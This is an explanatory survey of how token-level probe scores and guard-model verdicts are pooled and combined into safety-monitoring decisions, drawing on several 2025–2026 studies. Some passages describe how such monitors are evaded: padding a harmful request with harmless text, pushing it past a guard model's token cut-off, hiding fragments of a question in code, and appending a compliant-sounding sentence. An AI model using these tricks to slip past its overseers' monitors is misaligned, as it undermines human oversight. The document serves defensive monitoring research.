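Raters usually give one label to a whole conversation, but a probe can produce a score at every token. Pooling combines these scores into a single number, which an operator compares with a threshold. The pooling rule matters most for long inputs, where the dangerous part may be a few words among many thousands.

### The main pooling rules

Suppose an input has T tokens with scores s₁ to s_T, where a higher score means more danger. For example, a 1,000-token input might have 20 consecutive harmful tokens in the middle that score +4 each, while the other 980 tokens score −2 each.

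| Pooling rule | Formula | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_T) / T | −1.88 |
| Maximum | largest sₜ | +4 |
| Last token | s_T | −2 |
| Attention-weighted mean | Σ wₜsₜ, where wₜ = exp(aₜ) / Σ exp(aⱼ) | +2.5 |
| Exponential moving average | largest mₜ, where mₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁ and m₀ = 0 | +4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest average of w consecutive scores | +4 |

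The attention-weighted mean uses a second learned score, aₜ, which sets how much each token counts. The table assumes that aₜ is 5 higher for the harmful tokens than for the rest, which gives those 20 tokens 75% of the total weight. The exponential moving average is a running score that gives older tokens less and less weight, and its highest value is the input's score. With α = 0.5, as in the table, the newest token has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The rolling means in the table use a window of 20 tokens.

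A language model's activations at each token depend on the text before it as well as on the token itself. The last token in this example can therefore have a high score too, if its activations still reflect the harmful request.

### Dilution and accumulated false alarms

Suppose each harmful token scores +4 and each harmless token scores −2. In a 1,000-token input, 20 harmful tokens raise the mean by only 0.12, from −2 to −1.88. The mean exceeds a flagging threshold of 0 only if more than a third of the tokens are harmful. An attacker can easily exploit this by pasting 40 harmless tokens into a 20-token harmful request, which lowers its mean from +4 to 0.

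Attention weighting delays this dilution but does not prevent it. In an input of a million tokens, the same 20 harmful tokens would get only 0.3% of the weight, and the pooled score would be −1.98. To keep half of the weight, the harmful tokens would need an aₜ that is 3.9 higher than that of the other tokens in an input of 1,000 tokens, and 10.8 higher in an input of a million. Training only on short inputs does not require a probe to learn such a large difference.

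*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the exponential moving average for probes to address dilution. They trained a linear probe on averaged activations to recognize requests about biological weapons, and changed only the pooling at test time. With the mean, the probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which costs about 0.6% as much to run as the main model. With the moving average, it did better than a classifier that costs about 2% as much.

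Rules that take a maximum have the opposite weakness, because one harmless spike can trigger them. Suppose one harmless token scores +10 and all the others score −2. The maximum is +10 and the moving average reaches +4, the same as for the real attack in the table. The highest 20-token average is only −1.4, so averaging over the longer window gives some protection.

Even with windows, false alarms accumulate as inputs get longer. If each of n independent harmless windows crosses the threshold with probability p, the chance that the input is flagged is

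1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p, the chance that a single window raises a false alarm, is 1 in 100,000. If windows were independent, an input with 100 of them would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, which an operator might find acceptable, but an input with 100,000 would have a 63% chance. The true rate would be lower because neighbouring windows share most of their tokens and so are not independent. If the 100,000 windows behaved like 10,000 independent ones, the chance would be about 10%.

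The operator could use a higher threshold for longer inputs. To bring the false positive rate on 100,000 independent windows back to 0.1%, p, the false positive rate per window, would have to fall to 1 in 100 million. If window scores followed a bell curve, this would mean raising the threshold from 4.3 to 5.6 standard deviations above the average. A strong attack would still score above that threshold. With the mean, making an input a thousand times longer cuts the effect of a fixed attack by a factor of a thousand. The maximum therefore works better on long inputs in principle, provided that extreme scores on harmless text are as rare as a bell curve implies.

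### Google DeepMind's tests on million-token inputs

The January 2026 cyber attack study by Kramár and colleagues also directly tests pooling on very long inputs. Their probes read activations from halfway through the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The listed training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 conversations that became malicious over several turns. The table shows how they used each kind of data.

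| Kind of data | Training | Setting the threshold | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversations of several turns, harmless and malicious | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, harmless and malicious | No | No | Yes |
| Disguised attacks | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appeared in more than one split, and the researchers made the test data differ from the rest in other ways too. The ordinary training prompts came from one Google product and the ordinary test prompts from another. The researchers set the threshold on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding and tested on ordinary prompts that were all about coding.

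Each long prompt was built from a short request. Gemini was asked to recall related public code repositories, which were added around the request until the prompt was close to the model's limit. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the malicious versions, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The attack is therefore a tiny, unbroken part of the input, which is the case where averaging should do worst.

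The probes in the table below differ mainly in their pooling. Several have "heads", which score the tokens separately, and these probes add up the heads' results.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Trained with attention, maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
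| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum, standard number of heads | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling windows with attention (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The results match the arithmetic. The mean and attention probes missed nearly all of the long attacks, while the pure maximum probes caught nearly all of them but raised many false alarms. The attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' results, although they describe its problem as flagging too many long inputs.

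The probe the researchers selected slides a 10-token window along the input, takes the attention-weighted mean inside each window, and scores the input by the highest mean. The weights within each window sum to one, so hundreds of thousands of tokens elsewhere can't dilute that window's mean. A version trained with windows but using each head's maximum at inference had a slightly lower overall error, but the researchers preferred the windowed version because the other's result was much less certain. Maximum-based probes in general varied widely with their random starting weights, which may explain part of the gap between flagging 82% and 8% of harmless prompts.

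All of the thresholds came from short inputs, so the table shows what happens when an operator reuses a threshold on long inputs, not how well each probe ranks long inputs. A higher threshold for long prompts might have removed some of the maximum probes' false alarms, and a lower one might have helped the attention probe.

The sample of long prompts was also small. The researchers removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they matched requests in the training data, which left 436. Missing 3.0% of these instead of 1.3% is a difference of at most seven or eight attacks. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts, or ten out of 812. If 1% of the example platform's conversations were this long, that rate would add about 1,200 false alarms a day.

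### What training on long inputs achieved

When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the attention probe's training, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%. Its overall weighted error was then 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. Attention pooling can therefore handle a million tokens if the probe learns to give irrelevant code almost no weight.

The drawback was a 22-fold increase in training cost. The activations for a set of million-token prompts don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the team had to build a system to move data in and out. The increase applies each time a company trains a probe, but running the finished probe still costs little. A developer who needs only one probe may find the increase acceptable, since the original training cost is small. It was a serious obstacle for Kramár and colleagues because they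 were testing thousands of designs.

Some of those designs came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and arrived at a form of maximum pooling without being told to. Its final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. The researchers count this design among those that learned only from short inputs, but the score that guided the search included results on long prompts. Its results are therefore weaker evidence that a design can handle long inputs without exposure to them.

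Other weaknesses remained even with better pooling. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5% of the multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security.

### Guard models and long text

Dilution also affects classifiers that read text instead of activations. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models on unsafe passages hidden in inputs of 250 to 32,000 tokens. Recall fell steadily with length, by more than 50% on average. To separate the effects of length and dilution, the study lengthened some inputs with harmless text and others by repeating the unsafe passage. The paper concludes that the models failed because the unsafe share of the text was small, not because the inputs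 were long.

One remedy is to split the input and classify each piece. Chen and colleagues improved the average result of six guard models by 22% this way when they chose the settings according to the length and type of input. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that classifies overlapping windows of the input separately and flags the whole input if any window is unsafe. Many other guard models process only the first 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, so an attacker can use harmless text at the start to push the request past the cut-off.

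Flagging a document if any window is judged unsafe is maximum pooling on a larger scale, and false alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose a guard model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless windows. A 100,000-token document has about 99 windows if each is 2,000 tokens long and starts 1,000 tokens after the previous one starts. If errors in different windows were independent, the model would flag about 9% of harmless documents of that length. Checking every window also delays the answer if the check has to finish first.

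Splitting a long input into windows fails if each window looks harmless on its own. Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham et al.) describes attackers who broke a dangerous question into fragments, hid them among the functions of a computer program, and asked the model to put them together. A window that covers only one fragment contains no dangerous request. A classifier is more likely to detect such an attack once the model starts to reassemble the question in its reply.

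### When the evidence is spread out

Averaging did better in a study of another kind of monitoring. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a mistake by the model could cause serious harm. They used synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o for training, then tested the probes on six outside datasets that included medical records, mental health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

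The researchers compared six pooling rules. Attention did best on the development data. A softmax-weighted mean, in which a token's danger score determines its weight, did slightly better than attention on the test data, and the plain mean was close behind. The last token did consistently poorly. The maximum score and the maximum 40-token rolling mean came close to the best rules only on a set of doctor–patient dialogues, perhaps because single words in them indicate high stakes.

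McKenzie and colleagues suggest that averaging worked best because the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation. A word such as "emergency" is weak evidence by itself. Their attention probe flagged a harmless question about picking up a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when they removed the word "emergency". A rule that takes the maximum score would be even more easily misled by such words.

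Their examples also show that averaging can hide a danger even in an input of one or two sentences. When a question about a jamming device mentioned research purposes, the word "jammer" had a high danger score, but the probe gave more weight to the reassuring words and classified the question as low-stakes. Putting a request for a holiday itinerary before a request for instructions on harassing people also lowered the score.

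The best probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. The best language model tested caught 55%. No test input was longer than 4,000 tokens, so the study provides little evidence about detecting attacks hidden in a million tokens of code. Whether a case is high-stakes also depends on the whole situation, whereas a weapons request may occupy a single line.

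### Long answers and compliance checks

Factual errors are often confined to a few words of a longer answer, which should favour taking the maximum over tokens. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) tested this by training detectors to recognize answers that contain false statements. Their detector converts each token's activations into 256 learned features, takes the maximum of each feature over the whole answer, and combines these maxima into one score. The maxima can come from different tokens, so the detector can combine several clues, unlike a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring token.

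The researchers tested three language models at two length limits, with answers averaging 188 to 983 tokens. The maximum had the highest AUROC in all six cases. Its lead over the mean was largest for Mistral-Nemo's long answers (0.849 to 0.728) but small for LLaMA-3.1-8B (0.861 to 0.851). These figures are uncertain because two of the models produced very few false long answers for training (69 and 35), and because another language model supplied the labels using only its own knowledge.

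Fujikawa and Sato also show that pooling affects what a detector learns. With mean pooling, each of the T tokens in an input contributes 1/T of the signal that adjusts the detector's weights, so a few informative tokens have little influence on training. If s of the tokens are informative and the rest contribute nothing, the squared training signal is larger with max pooling than with mean pooling, by a factor that grows as (T/s)². With 20 informative tokens in 1,000, (T/s)² is 2,500. Real tokens are never completely uninformative, so the actual advantage is smaller.

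Taking the maximum helped only when the detector extracted features before pooling. On short answers, the maximum of the learned features beat the mean in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the maximum of the raw activations did worse than the mean in 9 of the 12. An extreme value in a raw activation may have nothing to do with factual errors.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could tell if cases broke written rules such as privacy laws. Using the last token worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 areas of regulation. The mean over response tokens reached 0.932, the maximum 0.885 and the mean over all tokens 0.853. No text was longer than 512 tokens, and each ended with the description of the case, so the activations at the last token could summarize the case.

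That advantage depends on how the text ends. When Sadhu and colleagues moved the rule to the end, the AUROC fell to 0.668. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence after the case reversed the verdict on 72% of the violations the probe had caught, while adding a sentence with the opposite message before the case changed almost nothing. An attacker could therefore defeat the probe by adding a compliant-sounding sentence at the end. On a separate set of long transcripts, most of which exceeded the probe's reading limit, its AUROC was 0.46, no better than chance. The probe also scored just as well when the researchers deleted the rule, so it was detecting a general impression of wrongdoing rather than checking compliance.

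A pooling rule can also perform worse because the probe was trained for a different one. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUROC on truthfulness. But every probe was trained only on last tokens, which did not prepare it to score the others. The mean did slightly better than the last token on the sentiment of reviews, where opinions appear throughout the text, although the difference could be due to chance.

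### Matching the window to the evidence

These results look contradictory, but a simple calculation explains most of them. The mean and the maximum are the two extremes of a rolling window, since the mean uses a window as long as the input and the maximum uses a window of one token. Suppose harmless token scores vary independently with standard deviation σ, and a dangerous passage raises k consecutive scores by h. The average of w scores varies with standard deviation σ/√w. A window inside the passage rises by the full h, while a longer window that contains the passage rises by hk/w. Measured in standard deviations, the passage stands out by

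h√w / σ if w ≤ k, and hk / (σ√w) if w ≥ k.

As the window lengthens, the first expression grows and the second shrinks, so the passage stands out most when the two are the same length. The table applies the formula to an input of 1,000 tokens with σ = 2. In one case, danger raises the scores of 20 tokens by 6 each, as in the earlier example. In the other, it raises every token's score by 0.5.

| Window length | 20 tokens raised by 6 | All 1,000 tokens raised by 0.5 |
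|---|---|---|
| 1 (maximum) | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 13.4 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 (mean) | 1.9 | 7.9 |

For comparison, the highest of 1,000 independent harmless scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. A 20-token window clearly distinguishes the short passage from ordinary variation but not the spread-out danger, while the mean clearly distinguishes the spread-out danger but not the short passage. These exact figures would not hold on real data, because neighbouring scores are correlated and harmless inputs differ in subject.

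The calculation supports choosing a pooling rule based on how concentrated the evidence is. Short windows suit an attack hidden in a codebase, and averaging suits a judgment about a whole conversation. The last token suits evidence that is spread out but already gathered into the language model's final activations. The best choice can differ even between similar tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) measured how much texts dealt with environmental, social and governance topics, and found that the last token did best on environmental topics and the maximum did best on the other two.

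An operator looking for rare dangers does not know in advance how long the dangerous passages will be, and an attacker can choose their length. Averaging over the whole input is therefore a risky default, even if it does well on typical inputs, because anyone can dilute a request by adding text. Sliding windows of several lengths would cover more cases, but each length adds false alarms and needs its own threshold. Test data should also include the same danger at several lengths and positions, since short inputs alone would not reveal the difference between the attention probe and the selected probe in the DeepMind study.

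### Smoothing and weighted loss in Constitutional Classifiers++

Long replies raise a further problem, because a company may want to stop a dangerous answer while the model is still writing it. The probe then has to score every token, although each training label covers a whole exchange between user and model. To address this, Cunningham and colleagues changed the training of their linear probe in two ways.

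The first change is smoothing. At each token, the probe uses the average of its last 16 logits:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

The average crosses the threshold only if the score stays high over several tokens, so one stray high score doesn't stop a harmless reply. In use, the researchers replace this average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

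The second change concerns the loss, the error that training minimizes. Many dangerous exchanges begin harmlessly. If every token counts equally, training penalizes the probe for giving that harmless opening a low score, because the label for the whole exchange is "harmful". When the same opening appears equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges, the probe learns to give it a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss at each token by

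wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ),

where τ controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. They set it to 1.

Suppose an exchange has 100 scored positions, of which 90 have a smoothed logit of −4 and 10 have +3. The table shows the average loss under each kind of weighting.

| Label of the exchange | Equal weights | Weights that favour high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.62 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | 0.32 | 3.02 |

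If the exchange is harmful, equal weighting penalizes the probe heavily for the 90 low scores, even though they may be correct. The new weights give those positions less than 1% of the total, so the loss almost disappears. If the exchange is harmless, the ten high scores are false alarms, and the new weights concentrate on them, making the loss about nine times as large as with equal weights. The new weighting suits a system in which a single high score blocks the rest of the reply. Weighting by the absolute value of the logit would not work, because it would again penalize confident low scores before the harm begins.

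This resembles the softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues, which uses the weights to combine the scores into one prediction. Here the weights apply to the training errors, and the probe still makes a prediction at each token. Because the weights depend on the probe's own scores, if the probe gives a high score to the wrong part of a harmful exchange, training at first reinforces the mistake. Harmless exchanges that contain similar text can correct it, but there may be few of these for a rare kind of danger.

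Cunningham and colleagues tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, so the differences between probes come from how well each one ranks harmful exchanges above harmless ones. The probe with neither change missed the most attacks. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number missed, and combining them reduced it the most.

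Training probes on the highest probability reached so far matches how the system behaves in use, but these probes did worse than those trained with the weighted loss, even when training introduced the maximum gradually. A likely reason is that only the highest-scoring position affects the weights, so the probe learns from very little of each exchange. A probe that read all of the model's layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

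Windows of about 16 tokens gave the best results, and much shorter or much longer windows missed more attacks. The calculation predicts this pattern for dangerous passages of moderate length. The team cut the test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of the length of the DeepMind prompts, so each exchange had far fewer chances for a false alarm.

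## Combining several detectors

A platform can run several detectors on the same conversation, such as a probe, a guard model and a specialist classifier for each kind of danger. The operator of such an ensemble needs a rule for combining the detectors' scores or votes into one decision. The two basic choices are the average and the maximum, as with pooling the parts of a single input.

### The average and the maximum

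Suppose ten detectors score every conversation, and the operator wants the ensemble to flag 1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that each detector's scores on harmless conversations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of the others. The average of the ten scores then has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32, so a threshold of 0.74 flags 1% of harmless conversations. If the operator uses the maximum score instead, each detector may exceed the threshold on only about 0.1% of harmless conversations, so the threshold must be 3.09.

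Suppose a danger raises one detector's score by 4 and leaves the other nine unchanged. The average rises by 0.4 and catches 14% of such cases. The maximum catches 82%, because the one raised score usually exceeds the threshold of 3.09. If a danger instead raises all ten scores by 1, the average catches 80% and the maximum 17%. The table also includes some cases between these extremes. Its last column shows the results of flagging a conversation if either rule fires, with half of the false alarms allotted to each.

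| Detectors that respond | Average | Maximum | Either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, by 4 | 14% | 82% | at least 76% |
| 2, by 3 | 33% | 72% | at least 62% |
| 3, by 2 | 33% | 36% | at least 27% |
| 5, by 1.5 | 52% | 25% | at least 42% |
| 10, by 1 | 80% | 17% | at least 72% |

At the extremes, using both rules gives a detection rate six to eight percentage points lower than choosing the better rule in advance. Choosing the wrong one lowers the rate by more than 60 points. At a stricter limit, where the ensemble may flag only 0.1% of harmless conversations, the average catches 3% of the dangers that one detector responds to, while the maximum catches 61%.

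Researchers who combine the results of several experiments face the same problem. Each experiment gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect. Leonard Tippett's test, from 1931, uses only the smallest p-value, which in the example is the same as taking the maximum. Ronald Fisher's test, published a year later, adds up −2 ln p over all the experiments. Either one tiny p-value or many moderately small ones can make that sum large. In the example, Fisher's test catches about 55% of the dangers that raise one score by 4 and just over 70% of those that raise all ten by 1.

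Higher criticism, which David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed in 2004 from an idea of John Tukey's, looks for a surplus of small p-values without fixing in advance how small they should be. It sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and computes

HC = maximum over i of √n (i/n − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)),

where pᵢ is the i-th smallest. Donoho and Jin proved that with a very large number of independent tests, this statistic detects sparse, weak signals whenever any method can, even if nobody knows how many signals there are or how strong they are. Ten detectors are too few for that guarantee to mean much, so an operator may as well apply the average and the maximum side by side.

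### Evidence from anomaly detection

Researchers in anomaly detection often have no labelled anomalies, so they can't test which detector to trust. In *Model Combination Methods for Outlier Ensembles*, Charu Aggarwal and Saket Sathe say that the rule for combining detectors' scores has a crucial effect on the results. In their theory, averaging the scores reduces random error (variance). Taking the highest score can reduce systematic error (bias) when most detectors give a well-hidden anomaly an ordinary score and one does not, but it also picks up the score of whichever detector has the largest random error on a given case.

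Several hybrid rules are meant to provide both benefits. *DCSO* (Zhao and Hryniewicki, 2018) describes the "average-of-maximum" rule, which splits the detectors into groups, takes the highest score in each group and averages the results. The "maximum-of-average" rule averages the scores within each group and takes the highest average. With the ten detectors in the example split into five pairs, this rule catches 48% of the dangers that one detector responds to and 31% of those that all ten respond to. Another rule, the threshold sum, discards low scores and adds up the rest, so that nine low scores can't cancel one high one.

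Zhao and Hryniewicki object that plain averaging lets poor detectors cancel out good ones, and that taking the highest score is unstable. Their method chooses a detector for each case according to how well each one did on similar training cases. Because they have no labels, they measure performance by agreement with the average score of all the detectors or, in another version, with the highest score. They report better results than fixed rules on most of ten benchmark datasets.

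Kandanaarachchi (2021), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Ensembles using Item Response Theory*, calls this kind of substitute for the truth circular, because the ensemble learns to imitate its own average. This can be harmful when dangers are rare. If only one specialized detector responds to a danger, it disagrees with the average, so a method that rewards agreement will tend to ignore that detector. Kandanaarachchi instead uses a model from educational testing, which treats how anomalous a case is as a hidden quantity, like a student's ability, and gives more weight to detectors that measure it precisely. That quantity is still estimated from the detectors' joint scores, so a lone specialist probably loses weight under this method too.

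All of these rules need the scores to be on one scale. In Kandanaarachchi's illustration, seven detectors score 100 data points, and one detector gives much larger numbers than the rest. Unadjusted, it would dominate both the average and the maximum. Zhao and Hryniewicki suggest subtracting each detector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This is usually good enough for averaging, but not for the maximum, because a detector that occasionally gives harmless cases an extreme score would still cause most of the false alarms. It is safer to replace each score with the share of harmless cases that score at least as high, so that a value of 0.0001 means the same thing for every detector.

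### An override for strong signals

Peysakhovich and Sieradzki (2026), in *How to spot outliers*, built an ensemble of detection methods to find errors in the daily valuations of 183 credit derivatives at the bank UBS. The system converts each method's score to the share of that method's past scores that were no higher, so 0.95 means at least as high as 95% of them. It then takes a weighted average of the converted scores and marks a valuation green below 0.70, amber from 0.70 and red from 0.95. If three or more methods mark a valuation red, the result is red whatever the average, so low scores from the other methods can't cancel the alarm.

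Suppose five methods have equal weight, and three give a score of 0.96 while the other two give 0.30. The average is 0.696, which is green, but the override turns it red. The override would not help if only one specialized method detected the danger. If that method gave 1.00 and the other four gave 0.50, the average would be 0.60 and the valuation would stay green. The scale also can't separate the most extreme scores. With about 89 days of past scores for each series, a score slightly above the previous record and one far above it both become 1.00. A platform would need far more harmless data to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand score from a one-in-a-million score.

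The ensemble's F1 score was 61–79% across four datasets, compared with 6–66% for the best single method, and its AUROC was four to six percentage points higher. The researchers had no confirmed errors to test on, so they inserted eight kinds of artificial error. They also tuned the ensemble on labelled data from the test period, which may have inflated its scores.

All six statistical methods missed every frozen value, an error in which the system repeats the previous day's number. Since the previous day's number was normal, the copy looks normal too. A simple rule that compares each day's number with the previous day's caught every frozen value. No combination of the six methods could have caught them, because none of the methods contained the information needed to detect them.

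### Averaging copies of one model

Developers often build an ensemble by training the same model several times from different random starting weights. Because these copies learn to detect the same things, none of them is a specialist whose high score would be lost when averaged with the others' low scores. The copies differ mainly through random error, which averaging reduces.

Averaging the scores of several copies of a detector can help most with rare dangers, because a model's scores depend heavily on chance when it has seen only a few examples. Suppose the true scores of harmless conversations have a standard deviation of 1, and each copy adds random error of the same size. To flag 0.1% of harmless conversations, a single copy needs a threshold of 4.37. If a rare danger has a true score of 4, that copy catches it 36% of the time. Averaging ten copies reduces the random error, which lowers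 the threshold to 3.24, and the ensemble catches the same danger 99% of the time. But a danger with a true score of 2 is below both thresholds. A single copy catches it 0.9% of the time, when random error raises its score enough, and the ensemble almost never does.

Experiments with image classifiers fit this account. In *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023), Wei-Yin Ko, Daniel D'souza and colleagues combined networks that shared the same design and training data. Accuracy on the worst classes and on minority groups improved markedly, and kept improving with more copies long after the gains for the majority had levelled off. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024), Kajetan Schweighofer and colleagues found a less regular pattern with photographs of faces and medical images. Some groups gained more than others, depending on how much the copies disagreed about each group, as the example would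 lead us to expect, because averaging can only remove errors on which the copies differ.

Asking one language model the same question several times gives much less variety than retraining it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models judge which of two answers was better and took the majority of repeated votes. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the errors of repeated votes correlated at 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five.

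### How correlation reduces the number of votes

If n scores have the same variance σ² and each pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

An average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent scores:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04 independent votes. However many detectors an operator adds, m can never exceed 1/r.

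Correlated noise undermines the main advantage of averaging. If the noise in the ten-detector example had a correlation of 0.39, the threshold for the average would have to rise from 0.74 to 1.56 to keep false alarms at 1%. The average would then catch 20% of the dangers that raise every score by 1, down from 80%. The maximum would still catch about 82% of the dangers that raise one score by 4, because its threshold would not need to rise.

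### Nine language-model judges

The 0.39 figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave nine language models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. Individual models were wrong on 28–36% of the pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes.

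All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. An operator who treats a unanimous "safe" from nine models as nearly certain could be badly mistaken.

Kohli repeated the test on two more collections of sentences and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. The last column of the table shows the estimated accuracy of the majority if the judges' errors had been independent, roughly adjusted for some items being harder than others.

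| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (preferences) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority vote was clearly worse than the best single judge on three tasks and about equal to it on the fourth. An operator needs labelled data to know which judge is best, but a developer testing a safety classifier usually has some.

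The obvious remedies helped little. Adding judges beyond the first five contributed few effective votes, since those five supplied 90% of them. Models from the same company were only slightly more alike than models from different ones, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, with a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their patterns of agreement, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual majority vote and a majority vote of independent judges.

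Part of the correlation may come from the choice of material. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth four to six votes, but this comparison favours people because the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave. None of the tasks concerned safety, so the figure of two votes may not apply exactly to a panel of guard models.

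### Giving an independent detector enough power

Adding a detector that works differently from the rest seems better than adding another similar one, but under a majority vote it can correct an error only when the vote is close. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models judge whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. One vote can change the outcome only if the panel split 4–3, which happened for 16.2% of the 3,241 programs. The panel made 569 errors, and the test result could not correct 370 of them because the vote was not that close.

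The panel alone was right 82.44% of the time, and 85.62% of the time when the test result replaced a vote on the majority side in close cases. The test result alone was right 87.60% of the time, so reducing it to one vote in seven lost much of its value. In this setup, a failed test also proves that the program is wrong, so no number of favourable votes should outweigh it.

Replacing a random judge with the test result raised accuracy by 1.82 percentage points but left the effective number of votes practically unchanged (a difference of −0.04, within the margin of error). The effective number reflects the average correlation across all cases, while the benefit was confined to a sixth of them. An operator who wants to know whether a new detector helps with rare dangers has to look at the cases that the existing detectors miss.

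### The minority veto

If most judges tend to approve everything, an operator can let a few of them overrule the rest. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Consensus* (2025) with 14 language models that checked feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The feedback also came from language models, and human experts had judged about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

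Under majority vote, the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A veto, under which four votes were enough to reject an item, caught 30.9% but also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. Among 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, the veto would catch 23 invalid items, compared with 14 under majority vote, and wrongly reject about 42 valid ones. Jain and colleagues don't report how much valid feedback majority vote rejected, so it is unclear how many of those 42 it would also have rejected.

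A 4.5% error rate is tolerable when one item in 13 is bad, but not when danger is very rare. The example platform would raise about 450,000 false alarms a day while catching 31 dangerous conversations. A platform could use such a rule only on conversations that another detector had already flagged.

The veto still missed 69% of the invalid feedback, mainly because the judges tended to miss the same items. If each judge had independently caught 25% of the invalid items, all 14 would have missed the same item only about 2% of the time. All 14 actually missed between 26% and 29% of the invalid items (the paper gives both figures), and no voting rule can catch those. Only one to three judges voted to reject another 40% or so. Rejecting an item on a single vote would catch these too, but the 14 judges unanimously accepted only 58% of the valid items, so that rule could reject up to 42% of valid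 feedback.

Jain and colleagues chose four votes because that number gave the smallest error when estimating what share of each model's feedback was valid, not to catch as many errors as possible. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected items cancel out in that estimate, so the best rule for making it can differ from the best rule for catching dangers. They used human labels to find the number, so another platform would have to find its own.

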